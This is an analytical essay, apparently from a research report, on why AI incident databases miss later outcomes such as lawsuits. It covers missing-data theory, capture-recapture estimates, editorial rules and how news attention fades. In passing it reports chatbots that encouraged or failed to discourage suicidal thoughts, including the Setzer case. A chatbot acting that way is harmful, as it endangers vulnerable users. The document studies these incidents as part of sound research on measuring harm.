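A road crash that left no police record was probably minor, but severity is not the only thing that affects whether police record a crash. *Why U.S. Car Crash Reporting Is Broken* (Streetsblog USA, 2021) describes a study in Washington, D.C., where police had failed to record as many as 30% of emergency calls about drivers hitting pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, most often in Black and brown neighbourhoods. Part of the reason may be that officers generally have to record a crash only if someone needs medical transport or a motorist is likely to claim on insurance, and cyclists typically have no vehicle insurance.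 Anyone who relied on police records would think these neighbourhoods safer than they are.

In medicine, a legal duty to report makes a large difference to how many incidents are recorded. Dixon and Frase cite a 2005 analysis of two systems that covered New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period, a ratio of about 63 to 1. Not all of this gap is under-reporting, because the voluntary system was for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the mandatory one may have accepted milder cases. But different definitions seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. Another voluntary collection, run by a federal health agency, had only 103 registered providers in a country with 6,129 hospitals, and the agency warns against using it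 to calculate how common such events are.

Dixon and Frase also give an example from automated driving. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. The comparison is rough because investigating a crash takes more work than accepting a report, and more cars had these systems by the later period. But many earlier crashes must never have reached the agency's list.

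The gap may be far wider for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AIID had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers based their estimates on OpenAI's figures for its own users, which they extended to other companies' chatbots. Most of these conversations probably did not end in an injury. Still, the comparison shows that a database drawn from the news can miss almost all events of a common but private kind.

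### Three kinds of missing outcome

A researcher's options for handling missing outcomes depend on why they are missing, and statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents took place and the company paid the victim in 300 of them, so the true payment rate is 30%.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the incident. For example, a server fault might destroy half of a database's outcome records, whatever they contain. About 150 of the 500 known outcomes would still be payments, or 30%. The estimate is less precise, but it is not biased.

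Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on information the researcher has. Suppose that 600 of the incidents first appeared in English-language news and 400 in other languages. Companies paid in 20% of the English-language cases and 45% of the others, but the database has outcomes for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Of the 560 recorded outcomes, 132, or 24%, are payments. The researcher can correct this figure because the language of each first report is on file. Weighting each group by its true size gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45%, which is 30%. The correction works only if paid and unpaid cases in the same language are equally likely to be missing.

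Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing outcome itself, even among incidents with similar records. Confidential outcomes are an example, because a company that pays a victim may ask for secrecy in return, and there is usually no such agreement when it pays nothing. Suppose that 270 of the 300 payments are confidential, and that half of the 700 unpaid cases have a published outcome, such as a judge dismissing the claim. The database then shows 30 payments among 380 known outcomes, or 8%, when the true share is 30%. Weighting by language or country will not correct this, because paid cases are the most likely to be missing within every group.

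The researcher also cannot detect the problem from the database alone. If companies had paid in only 79 of the 1,000 cases and the database had captured a random 38% of outcomes, it would again show about 30 payments and 350 cases without one. This is the same difficulty as in the example of Wald's plane with two areas. Without outside information, any number of the 620 unknown outcomes, from none to all, could be payments, so the researcher can say only that the true share is between 3% and 65%.

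Allmendinger and colleagues studied company filings. When a filing does not disclose the kind of risk behind an incident, they cannot tell whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company did not report the cost. They also warn that the incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Weighting might correct some of this over-representation, but it would not show whether a company had left out a cost.

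Police are less likely to miss a crash as the injuries get worse, so a missing road record suggests a minor crash. Confidential settlements may instead hide serious incidents more often than minor ones, since a company has more reason to want secrecy when the injury is grave and the payment large. If so, someone who assumed from the road figures that unrecorded events are mostly minor would be wrong about the cases that matter most.

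Better data can sometimes turn the third kind of gap into the second. A researcher who has only police files can't see how much damage unrecorded crashes caused. Insurance claims show the damage in many of those crashes, so the researcher can estimate how reporting varies with damage and correct for it. For AI incidents, interviews with victims or their lawyers might allow a similar correction, if enough of them are free to answer.

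### Estimating what no list contains

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases appear on no list. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. With incidents, appearing on one list serves as the mark.

Suppose that one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, then its 200 incidents imply a total of 500:

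N = n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents on each list, and m is the number on both. The two lists contain 290 different incidents, so an estimated 210 are on neither.

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same kind of incident over the same period, and that someone has matched the entries correctly. If 15 of the 60 shared incidents have such different titles that nobody spots the match, m falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 667. The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other.

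Lists that draw on the same news stories violate this last assumption. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, the press covered 500 of them, and two databases contain independent samples of 200 and 150 from those 500. The expected overlap is 200 × 150 / 500, or 60, so the formula again gives 500. That is the number of incidents the press covered, and the method misses the other 500 because they could not have appeared on either list. If both databases are also more likely to include famous cases, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further, to 300 if they share 100 incidents.

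The survey data that Blincoe and colleagues reproduce allow a test of the formula on real accidents. Drivers who were unhurt in a crash that damaged their vehicle said whether they had told the police, their insurer, both or neither. Out of every 100 vehicles, drivers reported about 64 to the police and 79 to an insurer, including 58 to both. The two lists together contain about 85 vehicles and miss 15. The formula gives a total of about 87, which accounts for only two of the missing 15, because the lists depend on each other. Of the drivers who told an insurer, 74% had also told the police, compared with 27% of those who had not told an insurer.

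Public AI databases probably have the same fault, since they all depend mainly on the press. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD's monitor share many sources, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AIID and AIAAIC had similar reporting procedures. In May 2024 the AIID had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905. If 300 incidents had been in both, the formula would have given a total of about 1,980, and if 500 had been in both, about 1,190. Either total would be closer to the number of incidents in the news than to the number that happened.

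Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method, but in their chatbot study they treat database counts as a minimum and estimate the total from other data, such as the number of users.

The method has been more useful in fields with better lists. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel who served at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Known cases gave yearly rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed to the war and 0.38 for those who were not. Allowing for missing cases raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The lists had missed about 25% of cases among deployed personnel but only 14% among the others, so the known cases understated the extra risk among those who went to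 war.

Another study, *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), combines data from several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded. It divides the incidents into groups and estimates both the missing incidents and the missing deaths in each, which matters because one unrecorded shipwreck might have killed one person or a hundred. With data from three or more systems, researchers can also estimate some of the dependence between them. But adding more systems can't reveal a kind of incident that none of them could have recorded.

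The same arithmetic can estimate coverage. Suppose the list of 200 contains serious developments that the press reported, the list of 150 contains serious developments in court and regulatory records, and 60 are on both. The press reported 60 of the 150 developments in official records, so c is about 0.4. If the prior probability of a serious development is 0.4, the wait has been long and harmless endings are never announced, silence in the press lowers that probability to 0.29. But if another 500 serious developments ended in private agreements that neither journalists nor officials saw, the press reported only 200 out of 1,000, so c is 0.2 and the probability should be 0.35.

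## How incident databases gain and lose later developments

The database entry for an incident may never mention a resulting lawsuit, even if a newspaper reports it in full, because someone has to notice the article, submit it and link it to an event that may be years old. Databases handle these steps differently, so the absence of later reports means something different in each.

### From harm to entry

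Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. Moderate losses at each stage compound into a large overall loss. If 80% of cases get through each stage, only 26% get through all six. At 70% per stage, the figure is 12%.

The chance of inclusion also differs greatly between incidents. Mengesha and colleagues rate it by judgement, without percentages. They consider inclusion likely for sudden, dramatic harm that plainly involves AI, especially if the victim is outspoken, well resourced and English-speaking. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate chance to biased algorithms challenged in court, cases that surface in academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that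 governments keep quiet. They think slow, scattered harm to marginalised or remote groups is least likely to be included, particularly when somebody has a reason to keep it private.

Companies often have a legal reason not to document their failures. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who heads the organisation behind the AIID, points out that accident records are both safety data and possible evidence in product-liability cases. A company that documents a failure so that its engineers can learn from it may also be creating evidence for people who sue it.

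A later development, such as a lawsuit, has to pass through some of these stages again. Somebody has to report it, the report has to enter the database, and an editor has to attach it to the right entry. In the invented example below, 1,000 incidents all lead to a lawsuit. The 500 prominent incidents have a 90% chance of getting through each of the six stages and each of the three later steps, while the 500 obscure ones have a 60% chance at each.

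| Incidents | Enter the database | Entry also gains the lawsuit | Entry has no follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prominent | 266 | 194 | 72 |
| 500 obscure | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 289 | 199 | 90 |

The database includes the lawsuit in 69% of its entries overall, but in only 22% of the obscure ones. The overall figure is high almost entirely because of the prominent incidents, so anyone who used it for an obscure incident with no recorded lawsuit would underestimate the probability of a serious development. With a prior of 0.4, a long wait and no announcements of harmless endings, they would put that probability at 0.17 when it should be 0.34.

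### Who adds the later reports

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID through a web form, and a person reviews it. Since October 2026, editors have worked from a new version of their rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A contributor who finds an article about a known incident enters that incident's number on the form. If the number field is blank, an editor can create a new incident. Contributors who aren't sure should leave the decision to an editor, who searches the existing entries by company, system, place and case name.

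By mid-2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. In the 2025 copy of the database that Richards and colleagues studied, most contributors had submitted a single report and a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former editors. Whether an old incident gains a new report therefore depends a lot on what a few people read and how much time they have.

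Mengesha and colleagues learned from the AIID's correspondence with contributors that most submit articles they happen to come across. Some use keyword alerts, searches or machine translation to find more. But nobody, including the person who submitted an article in 2023, has a duty to check in 2025 whether the case went to court.

Richards and colleagues asked one prolific submitter how they decided when to stop searching for articles. The submitter kept going until further articles added nothing new or interesting, or until time ran out. An entry probably covers what the press knew at that point if the articles had become repetitive, but it may lack something already in print if the submitter ran out of time. The entry doesn't show why the search stopped, and in either case it stopped long before a slow lawsuit would have ended.

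The AI Incident Database's oldest entries came from a different search. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, started from existing lists of links, searched Google for keywords taken from them and opened the relevant results on the first three pages. A court ruling on the fourth page would have been left out unless Yoon found it another way or somebody added it later.

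The number of reports on an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58 in the 2025 copy of the AIID, does not measure public attention. The database's founders had hoped it would, because they assumed that many people would each submit an article about an incident that interested them. But one person often submits most of an incident's reports, so a minor robot accident that someone spends time on can end up with more reports than a national scandal that nobody had time for. The editors also prefer to leave out rewrites that add no new reporting, so a story that appeared in 200 newspapers may have only a few reports.

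The number of reports carries some information. The three incidents with the most recorded public reactions also had far more reports than usual, and Richards and colleagues found real controversies behind them. They still decided against using the count as a main factor in their analysis.

The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real fall in incidents. If the shortfall also affected articles about older incidents, a lawsuit filed over one that year was less likely to be added to the incident's entry than one filed in 2023.

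### One entry or several

The AIID treats later lawsuits and recalls as part of the original incident. In Atherton and McGregor's guide, this rule also covers sanctions and apologies. If a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice goes into the existing entry. A lawsuit can lead to a new entry if it is the first public sign of the harm. In that case, the editors may use the filing date as the incident's date if nobody can establish when the harm happened.

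The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* covers the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued that October. The entry has grown from 35 reports to at least 38. Its reports include The New York Times' *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager's Death* (2026), published almost two years after he died, so a reader can follow the case from the death to the settlement in one place.

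AIM works differently because software does the grouping. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. AIM adds new articles to an event for up to four days, to catch the peak of media coverage, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably form a separate event.

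The four-day limit makes sense for monitoring current events, but it is bad for tracing outcomes. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026) is an AIM entry dated 1 July 2026 about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and it includes the finding that Tesla was partly liable. Anyone counting AIM's incidents by entry date would place this crash seven years late. The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), an AIM entry on Setzer's death, is dated November 2024, nine months after he died and a few weeks after his mother sued.

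Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the patient sues a year later and the company settles a year after that. If contributors send in all the news, the AIID has one incident with follow-up. AIM may have three incidents, each with only a few days of articles. A researcher who counted incidents without follow-up would then find none in the AIID and three in AIM, even though the press coverage was the same. Split entries would also distort a capture-recapture estimate, because one case would look like several.

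To reduce such splitting, AIM finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries before it creates an entry, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. This can group a lawsuit with the original crash, but there are so many Tesla crashes that the right one may not be among the ten. AIM also generates an entry's summary when it first adds the entry, so even after a merge the summary may describe only the crash.

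For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. For 2024, eight matches were reduced to one. General stories account for some of the reduction, so the four-day limit does not explain all of it. Still, many of the matches were reports of self-harm or resulting lawsuits, as one would expect if follow-ups were becoming new entries.

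A lack of later articles in a single AIM entry is therefore almost no evidence about what happened. Suppose that a serious development has only a 2% chance of reaching the original entry. After a long period without later articles, a prior probability of 0.4 that such a development occurred would fall only to 0.395. Searching all of AIM for the victim's name or the company would be more informative, because AIM may well have the follow-up under another title.

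AIM can easily dominate a combined dataset. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,331 incidents involving children, excluding duplicates. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. A study of outcomes based on such a collection would rely mostly on entries that stop gaining articles after four days.

### What an AIID entry leaves out

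An AIID entry has a title, a description, an incident date, a list and a timeline of reports, and the names of the developer, the deployer and those harmed. It has no field for when somebody last searched for news or whether the matter is closed. The nearest thing to a search date is the date a contributor downloaded each article. That shows when a search last succeeded, but the entry doesn't record searches that found nothing.

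The AI Incident Database's *Incident 353* shows why this is a problem. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner. At one stage the entry had four reports: two news stories from 2019; a crash investigation, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020); and CBS12's *Tesla's autopilot feature at center of wrongful death lawsuit* (2022), published the week the case was due to go to trial. None of them could include the outcome, so a reader could not tell from the entry alone whether the court had postponed the trial, the parties had settled or a jury had reached a verdict that nobody had submitted to the database.

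Some entries, including the one on Setzer, have a "Responded" label. Under the current rules, a response can be the start of an investigation or the temporary suspension of a feature, so the label may appear when a case has barely begun. Readers can easily mistake it for a sign that the matter is over.

Descriptions don't reliably show the outcome either. Atherton and McGregor want them to be about 500 characters long and to change only if new information alters the basic account of the event, the harm or the AI's role. Editors may record a later ruling or repair in a separate note, but they don't have to. The note on Setzer's case reconstructs a timeline starting with his first use of Character.AI in April 2023. Another entry with equally important developments may have no note.

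Corrections can remove information as well as add it. If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should stop adding reports or revise the entry to reflect the doubt. If the evidence no longer supports any role for AI, they may reclassify the entry or remove it from the incident collection. This is good editing, but some of the clearest harmless endings, where the AI turned out to be uninvolved, can disappear from the list as a result. Readers can open an entry's edit history, and editors are supposed to explain any change to what an incident covers.

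Researchers who work from a downloaded copy of the whole database also miss any updates made after the download. Richards and colleagues used a copy from March 2025, which cannot include the later settlement in Setzer's case. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date of their copy and check important findings against the live site.

### Facts that editors cannot get

Some gaps would remain even with unlimited volunteers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties of editing the AIID's collection of more than 750 incidents, one of which is that an incident may have no clear end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also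 unclear when the harm stopped, since many children went into foster care and families came under severe financial strain. If a child returns home years later, that could be a follow-up or part of an incident that is still going on.

Reports also often lump similar events together. The AIID has a separate entry, Incident 711, for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such investigations may not distinguish one crash from another, so editors can't always attach the findings to the right ones. The separate entry is a practical exception to the rule that investigations belong with the original incident, and a reader who looks up one of the crashes may see no sign that a regulator is investigating it.

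Paeth and colleagues also distinguish information that is unavailable from information that is unattainable. A company's internal logs are unavailable to an editor who works from news stories, but an investigator might obtain them. If the company never kept logs, or somebody destroyed them, the information is unattainable. It may also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. A legal duty to report would therefore help only with unavailable information, as would more searching into an old incident.

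One remedy is to label what is uncertain. A classification scheme applied to part of the AIID marks each technical cause as known or potential. But only 188 of the more than 750 incidents had these labels in 2024, and the labels cover why a system failed, not how the case ended. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the AIID's basic editing method does not deal with uncertainty explicitly.

These labels are also hard to apply consistently. When reports did not confirm whether a child had been harmed, Jiao and colleagues recorded a plausible worst case. They had two people label the same 150 incidents and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The worst-case labels scored 0.58, which they call moderate. A single "outcome" field in a database would need to allow for "unknown" if two careful readers of the same articles often disagree about what may have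 happened.

### Counts as lower bounds

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database count is a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because the true amount of harm cannot be less than the amount on record. They add that so many incidents go unreported that even a list with some duplicates will probably fall short of the real total. This is convincing for common harms. AIM's 77 matches for 2025 may represent three individual cases, but both numbers are far below the researchers' estimate of 4 million conversations.

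The argument is weaker for rare and newsworthy events. If almost every fatal robotaxi crash reaches the press, few crashes are missing to offset the duplicates, and a monitor that lists each crash again when the family sues could easily overcount. The AIID also accepts allegations, so a bound based on its entries applies to alleged harm, not proven harm.

A few unusual entries can also make up most of a total. Mengesha and colleagues counted between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm in the AIID's 12 matches for 2025. Almost all came from two entries, one on OpenAI's figures for users with signs of suicidal thoughts and one on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. Only six of the 12 entries were about individuals who had harmed themselves or thought about suicide.

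The number of incidents with a recorded later development is a lower bound on how many had one, and the remainder is an upper bound on how many had none. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 distinct incidents in a database have a report of a lawsuit. If those reports are correct, at least 150 incidents led to a lawsuit and at most 850 did not. The true number without a lawsuit could be 800 or 300, so 850 should not be treated as an estimate. The bound also fails if the database splits one incident into several entries, because a lawsuit missing from one entry may be recorded in another.

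Treating the 850 as cases in which nobody sued mistakes sparse or missing data for an absence of harm, one of four problems Mengesha and colleagues see in raw incident counts. They instead rank the evidence, preferring a direct and authoritative count, then an estimate from several partial sources, then a range from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, they give no estimate and treat that as a finding. For example, they could not classify the trends in AI-related cyberattacks or deepfake scams, though both are often in the news.

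Atherton and McGregor give researchers a similar warning about countries and sectors with no records in the AIID. The warning applies most clearly to a country whose newspapers no regular contributor reads.

Lower bounds are least useful for comparing years. Mengesha and colleagues expect stable biases to cancel out in comparisons between two periods, provided that the method of measurement stays the same. The AIID's weak intake in 2022 shows that it doesn't always. If 100 incidents had follow-up one year and 60 the next, companies might have settled more cases in private, or one active volunteer might have stopped contributing.

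## How news coverage ends, including when nothing more happened

An incident database can add a follow-up only if somebody has published one, and news coverage of most events ends within days or weeks. Coverage often stops for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. The incident may already be over when the last article appears, or its worst effects may not have happened yet.

### The issue-attention cycle

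In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs published "Up and Down with Ecology", an article about why Americans' concern for social problems rises and falls. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups notice it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
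3. People realise how much a solution would cost, in money or in benefits that some of them would have to give up.
4. Interest declines because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and others are bored. By then another issue is often entering its second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes set up earlier often keep working on it.

The fourth stage can begin even if nobody has solved the problem. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that harm a minority, come from arrangements that help many other people, and don't stay exciting for long. Wrongly refused benefits fit this description better than robotaxi crashes do.

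Downs was writing about issues such as pollution, which stay in the news for years, while a single AI incident usually leaves the news much sooner. But his last stage applies to incidents too. An inquiry that opens when interest is high may publish its findings when hardly any journalists are still following the case.

### How fast attention fades

Wikipedia publishes daily page views, a convenient measure of public attention. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) used them to study 206 English and 80 Spanish articles about aircraft crashes. After the peak, views fell by a roughly constant percentage each day. For most crashes, this first phase lasted about 3 to 10 days.

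Among crashes that killed more than 40 people, those with more deaths had higher peaks of attention in the English edition, but the number of deaths had no significant relationship with how fast attention declined or how long the first phase lasted. For the same number of deaths, peak attention from English readers was about 50 times as high for a crash involving a North American airline as for one involving an African airline. If attention to AI incidents fades in the same way, two weeks without news would look much the same after a death as after a minor fault.

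Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed almost 9,000 Wikipedia pages for 300 days. The pages were about earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. The researchers modelled the readers of each page as two groups:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

Here S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak. The first term represents people with a passing interest and the second people with a lasting one. C₁ and C₂ set the groups' sizes, and β and α set how fast each one shrinks. For air accidents, the median β was 0.45 and the median α was 0.31. With these values, the first group halves about every day and a half, while the second is still about half as large on day 100 as on day 10. In all five categories, the second group typically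 became larger than the first 10 or 11 days after the peak. Views also tended to rise again around the first anniversary.

News reporting on an event seems to follow a similar timetable to reading about it. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 articles from around the time of 12 American disasters and attacks. On average, daily volume peaked five days after the event, at 8% of the articles for disasters and 9% for attacks, compared with a baseline of 3%. It returned to the baseline after ten days.

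The subject of the coverage also changed. By day 30, words such as "suspect" and "legislation" were more prominent in articles about attacks, so the later articles were more likely to deal with consequences. But Lugos and Gruppi's study stopped at day 30, and court cases can last much longer. The study included the Buffalo shooting of May 2022, and its references include a *USA Today* story from April 2025 about where the gunman's trial should take place.

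Mass shootings and hurricanes get far more coverage than most AI incidents. Landslides may be a closer match, since many are local events that few outlets report. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) identified 4,567 stories in German news about landslides around the world. The median story lasted one day, whichever continent the landslide was on. In *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (2017), An and Kwak found that when a topic entered the ten most prominent in a country's media, it stayed there for a single day 69.3% of the time. A topic can still get some coverage after leaving the top ten, so this figure exaggerates how abruptly reporting ends.

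Business news is more persistent. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), a study of how news affects share prices, found that 55% of articles about companies continued a story that was already running. An AI incident at a listed company may therefore get more follow-up than one at a school or a police department. However, the 55% includes any later article that closely resembles the first day's coverage, whether or not it reports a new development. The study also limited stories about legal disputes and mergers to 90 days, and commentary to two, so a settlement two years after the event would count as a new story.

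### Why journalists stop

One reason coverage ends is that stories lose their novelty. In *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), Wu and Huberman analysed how a million users of the link-sharing site Digg responded to thousands of stories. They described both the growth and the decline of attention with a single novelty factor, which shrinks as a story ages. On Digg it shrank so fast that they measured the change in minutes. They expected the speed to differ between media but the general pattern to be the same. An article reporting that a chatbot case is still before the court has little novelty, even if the case is important.

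Old stories also compete with new ones for space. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were among the most prominent subjects in the AIID between 2015 and 2018 but were covered much less afterwards. By 2019 reports had shifted towards systems that affect many people, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 ChatGPT brought another surge. Part of this may reflect what contributors chose to submit. Still, a journalist who wanted to revisit a warehouse accident from 2017 would have had to persuade an editor to make room for it alongside these newer subjects.

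Following a case for years also takes a lot of staff time. If a newspaper checked 100 AI incidents once a month for three years, it would make 3,600 checks. At ten minutes each, they would take 600 hours, and most would turn up nothing to print. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, note that American newspapers often report an arrest and then ignore the proceedings that follow. They link the lack of court coverage to shortages of reporters and the difficulty of the work. Newspapers do still cover the courts, but they can report on many hearings without following each arrest to its end. In March 2014, 36 of the 82 crime stories in the *Detroit Free Press* dealt with courts or prisons.

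The last obstacle is that some developments have no date. A verdict or an official report gives a journalist a reason to publish on a particular day, and García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that events such as the recovery of a plane's black box could revive interest in a crash. A software fix rolled out over several months, a patient's slow recovery, or a family's decision not to sue gives no such reason.

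Sealing laws can keep reporters from learning how or when a case ended. *It may be time for some privacy tweaks*, an editorial in the Long Island newspaper The Suffolk Times, explains that New York automatically seals a case if the defendant is acquitted or the charges are thrown out. A reporter who is not in court when the judge announces the result cannot get it from officials later, even on the same day. The newspaper can have a reporter in court for prominent cases but not for the many minor arrests it prints, so its readers are more likely to learn that a case began than that it ended well for the accused.

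### First claims and later reversals

Medical research is a good test of whether newspapers correct what they have reported, because later studies show which early findings were wrong. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, searched English-language newspapers for coverage of 4,723 studies linking a disease to a possible cause or marker. Newspapers reported 13.1% of the studies that were the first on their question, but only 2.4% of later studies.

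The gap was small for habits that readers could change, such as smoking, and very large for things they could not change, such as genes and brain scans.

| Subject of the study | First studies covered | Later studies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that people can change | 5 of 39 (12.8%) | 58 of 600 (9.7%) |
| Other causes and markers | 48 of 366 (13.1%) | 45 of 3,718 (1.2%) |

Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that newspapers covered 53 first studies that reported an effect and none of the 174 that found no effect. When they compared the 53 with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, 35 did not hold up. Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35. Only four articles told readers that an earlier claim had been refuted, and all four were about a supposed link between a gene and depression. The original study of that link had received 50 articles, while 11 later studies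 that failed to confirm it had received none.

A reader could have learned little from the absence of a correction. Of the 53 claims, 35 (66%) were wrong, and newspapers reported the refutation of only one. Of the other 52, 34 (65%) were wrong, so a reader who thought "I would have heard if it wasn't true" would have been mistaken about two times in three.

The study looked for articles only in the month after each scientific publication, so it would have missed a feature that revisited the question a year later. But an earlier paper, *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012), had found the same pattern among the ten most reported studies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from the 1990s. Seven were the first on their question, and later research refuted or greatly weakened all seven.

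The comparison with AI incidents is closest when an investigation later finds that an AI system was not involved, or when nobody can reproduce an alarming result. Like failed replications, these are negative results about an old story. One difference is that a car maker cleared of blame has a strong reason to tell the press, whereas a scientific claim rarely harms a company that could hire publicists to correct it. The small gap for changeable habits suggests that newspapers may return more often to products that readers use, such as chatbots and driver-assistance systems, than to software used inside a benefits office.

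Criminal charges are a closer match in another respect, because the first report usually rests on one side's allegation. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *How the Houston Chronicle's Coverage of Bond Misinforms the Public* (2022) examined 219 articles about defendants who had been free on bond and found that 196 dealt with the allegations rather than the outcome. Of the 270 charges the articles mentioned, 83 had been dismissed by the time of the analysis, 49 had ended in a guilty plea or verdict, and 120 were still pending.

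The centre is an advocacy group that supports bail reform, and its method probably exaggerates the problem. It found the articles by searching for "bail" and "bond", and a short item about a dismissal might contain neither word. One of its examples is more persuasive than the totals. In June 2017 the *Chronicle* published two articles, six days apart, about a man accused of aggravated assault. Prosecutors raised the charge to murder in April 2018 and dropped it in August 2019 because witnesses were unavailable. The newspaper published nothing further about him, so a reader who assumed that nothing more had happened would have missed both the murder charge and its dismissal.

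False accusations can also stay in print after the accuser withdraws them. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Why journalists need to think twice about reporting on arrests* (2019) describes twin brothers whom prosecutors charged with sexual assault in 2012. A Nebraska newspaper reported the charges. The accuser later recanted and pleaded guilty to making a false report, and prosecutors dropped the case.

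An outsider can check how criminal cases like these ended, since courts normally record the outcome. The Texas researchers used those records to find what the newspaper had left out. Many AI incidents never lead to a charge or a lawsuit, so nobody can use court records to measure how often the press missed their endings.

### The Tesla crash in Spring, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in the Houston suburb of Spring, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men inside died. Two days later, the Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) quoted a local constable, Mark Herman, who said authorities were certain that nobody had been driving. They had found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. The claim drew wide coverage because it suggested that the men had trusted Autopilot, Tesla's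 driver-assistance system, to drive the car alone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its first findings in May cast doubt on the story. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, a home security camera had recorded the owner getting into the driver's seat. The car travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. Autopilot requires both cruise control and automatic steering, and in the investigators' tests automatic steering was not available on that part of the road.

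The clear correction came on 21 October, six months after the crash, when the NTSB (2021) announced that somebody had been in the driver's seat at impact. It had established this from damage to the steering wheel and from the car's data recorder. The car had reached 67 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 30.

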